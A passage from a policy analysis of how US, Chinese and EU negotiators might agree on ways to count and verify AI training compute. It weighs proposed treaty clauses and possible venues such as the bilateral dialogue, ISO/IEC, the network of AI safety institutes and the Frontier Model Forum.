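Washington would have its own trouble with clause 2, because American companies want to hide the three separate amounts. Reporting only the sum would solve this but make the figure harder to audit. American security officials would also hesitate to give Beijing a list of the country's largest clusters under clause 5. Critics could easily attack a panel that includes a Chinese expert, as in clause 8, as the globalist regulation that Trump says he opposes, even if its findings are not binding.

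Clause 7 is the difficulty for Brussels because the period for objecting to a delegated act can last six months, so a change agreed at one review might still be waiting to take effect when the next began. Revised guidelines would be quicker but wouldn't bind providers. Clause 8 would also have to leave legal questions to the EU's Court of Justice, so the panel could estimate a total but couldn't rule on whether an activity counts under European law.

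Clause 6 would cause more disagreement within each country than among the three governments. European companies would complain that a developer could stay within the Commission's 30% margin and still exceed the annex's 10% margin. American officials who distrust China would say that a 30% margin allows cheating, much as their predecessors said of seismic estimates.

Clauses 1 and 3 should cause the least argument. European developers might need to report integer operations separately, because the AI Act doesn't count them. Counting an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one gives no one much of an advantage, although developers would prefer not to disclose which number formats they use.

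### Where they could negotiate

#### The bilateral dialogue

Both presidents are paying attention to the dialogue, but it is part of the trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry says the two sides held their first AI discussion under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent leads the American side, and Mint reports that his department and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule. He can trade one issue against the other, which a purely technical delegation could not. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips can also stop the AI talks.

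The U.S.-China incident channel also has little staff work behind it so far, and it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would run it or what would follow an alert. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Such a subgroup could work on definitions of compute.

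American officials would ask whether agreeing on a counting method would help China catch up. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that a technical lead of even a few months could matter, and that talks on non-technical subjects such as risk management carry less danger. Discussing a counting method is mostly safe by that standard, since the formulas and the European Commission's list of activities are already public, but sharing the breakdown of an actual training run is not.

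Scholars cannot commit a government, but they could do part of the preparation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests using unofficial talks (Track II dialogues) for less sensitive subjects. Shih and colleagues discuss how the United States and China could develop verification tools that both would trust. Their collaboration shows that Chinese and Western researchers can at least write about the subject together.

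The EU would have to join later or negotiate with each power separately. The UN would include everyone, and both Beijing and Brussels have spoken in favour of a role for it, but it is the venue the Trump administration is least likely to accept.

#### Standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee on AI in which American, Chinese and European national bodies take part. It decides by consensus, and its standards are voluntary unless a law refers to them. This makes it slow, but also less exposed to short-term disputes between Washington and Beijing.

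No standards body is known to have published an international standard for training compute. The nearest work concerns number formats. The IEEE, the engineers' professional association, already has a standard that defines FP16 and FP32, and one of its working groups has been drafting formats for machine learning, including 8-bit ones. That would help with clause 3 and with comparing chips, but not with clause 2, which is the hard part. Engineers can define an operation precisely, but whether to count the operations behind a discarded text depends on what lawmakers want the total to show.

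#### The network of national institutes

Government institutes that test AI models formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the founding members, but China was not. Lee and Hedlin add that China still has no central body like the American institute, because its internet regulator, industry and science ministries, planning commission and other agencies share oversight. If China were invited to join, the first question would be which body should represent it.

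The network could still do useful work on measurement without China. Its members could train a small model together, keep complete logs, and have each institute independently estimate the total compute. The differences between the estimates would show how large a tolerance an agreement needs. Training a model with 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, like one in the Commission's examples, would cost about $110,000 in chip time at Heim's price for an H100. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $14 million, nearly the whole annual budget of the American institute, which Lee and Hedlin put at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British one.

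If the members published the logs and the recipe, Chinese researchers could repeat the exercise on Ascend chips and challenge the result.

#### Industry bodies

The Frontier Model Forum already has a written method for measuring compute, and its members have the data to test it. But four American companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Forum. Governments could use the method as a technical draft, though they would have to change it to fit European law.

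The industry benchmark MLPerf is closer to neutral, because Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Inspur have entered its tests. It could supply measured speeds for clause 4, but deciding which activities count is outside its purpose.

Companies could also start before governments agree. Dean and Larsen want each developer's regular disclosure to include how it calculated its figures, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the company classed as unrelated to capabilities, so that outsiders could judge whether the classification was fair. If American companies published such reports, Chinese ones could adopt the format without their government having to accept an American rule. They might see little reason to, unless a market they wanted to sell in required it. Of the three jurisdictions, only the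 EU has a law that could impose such a requirement.
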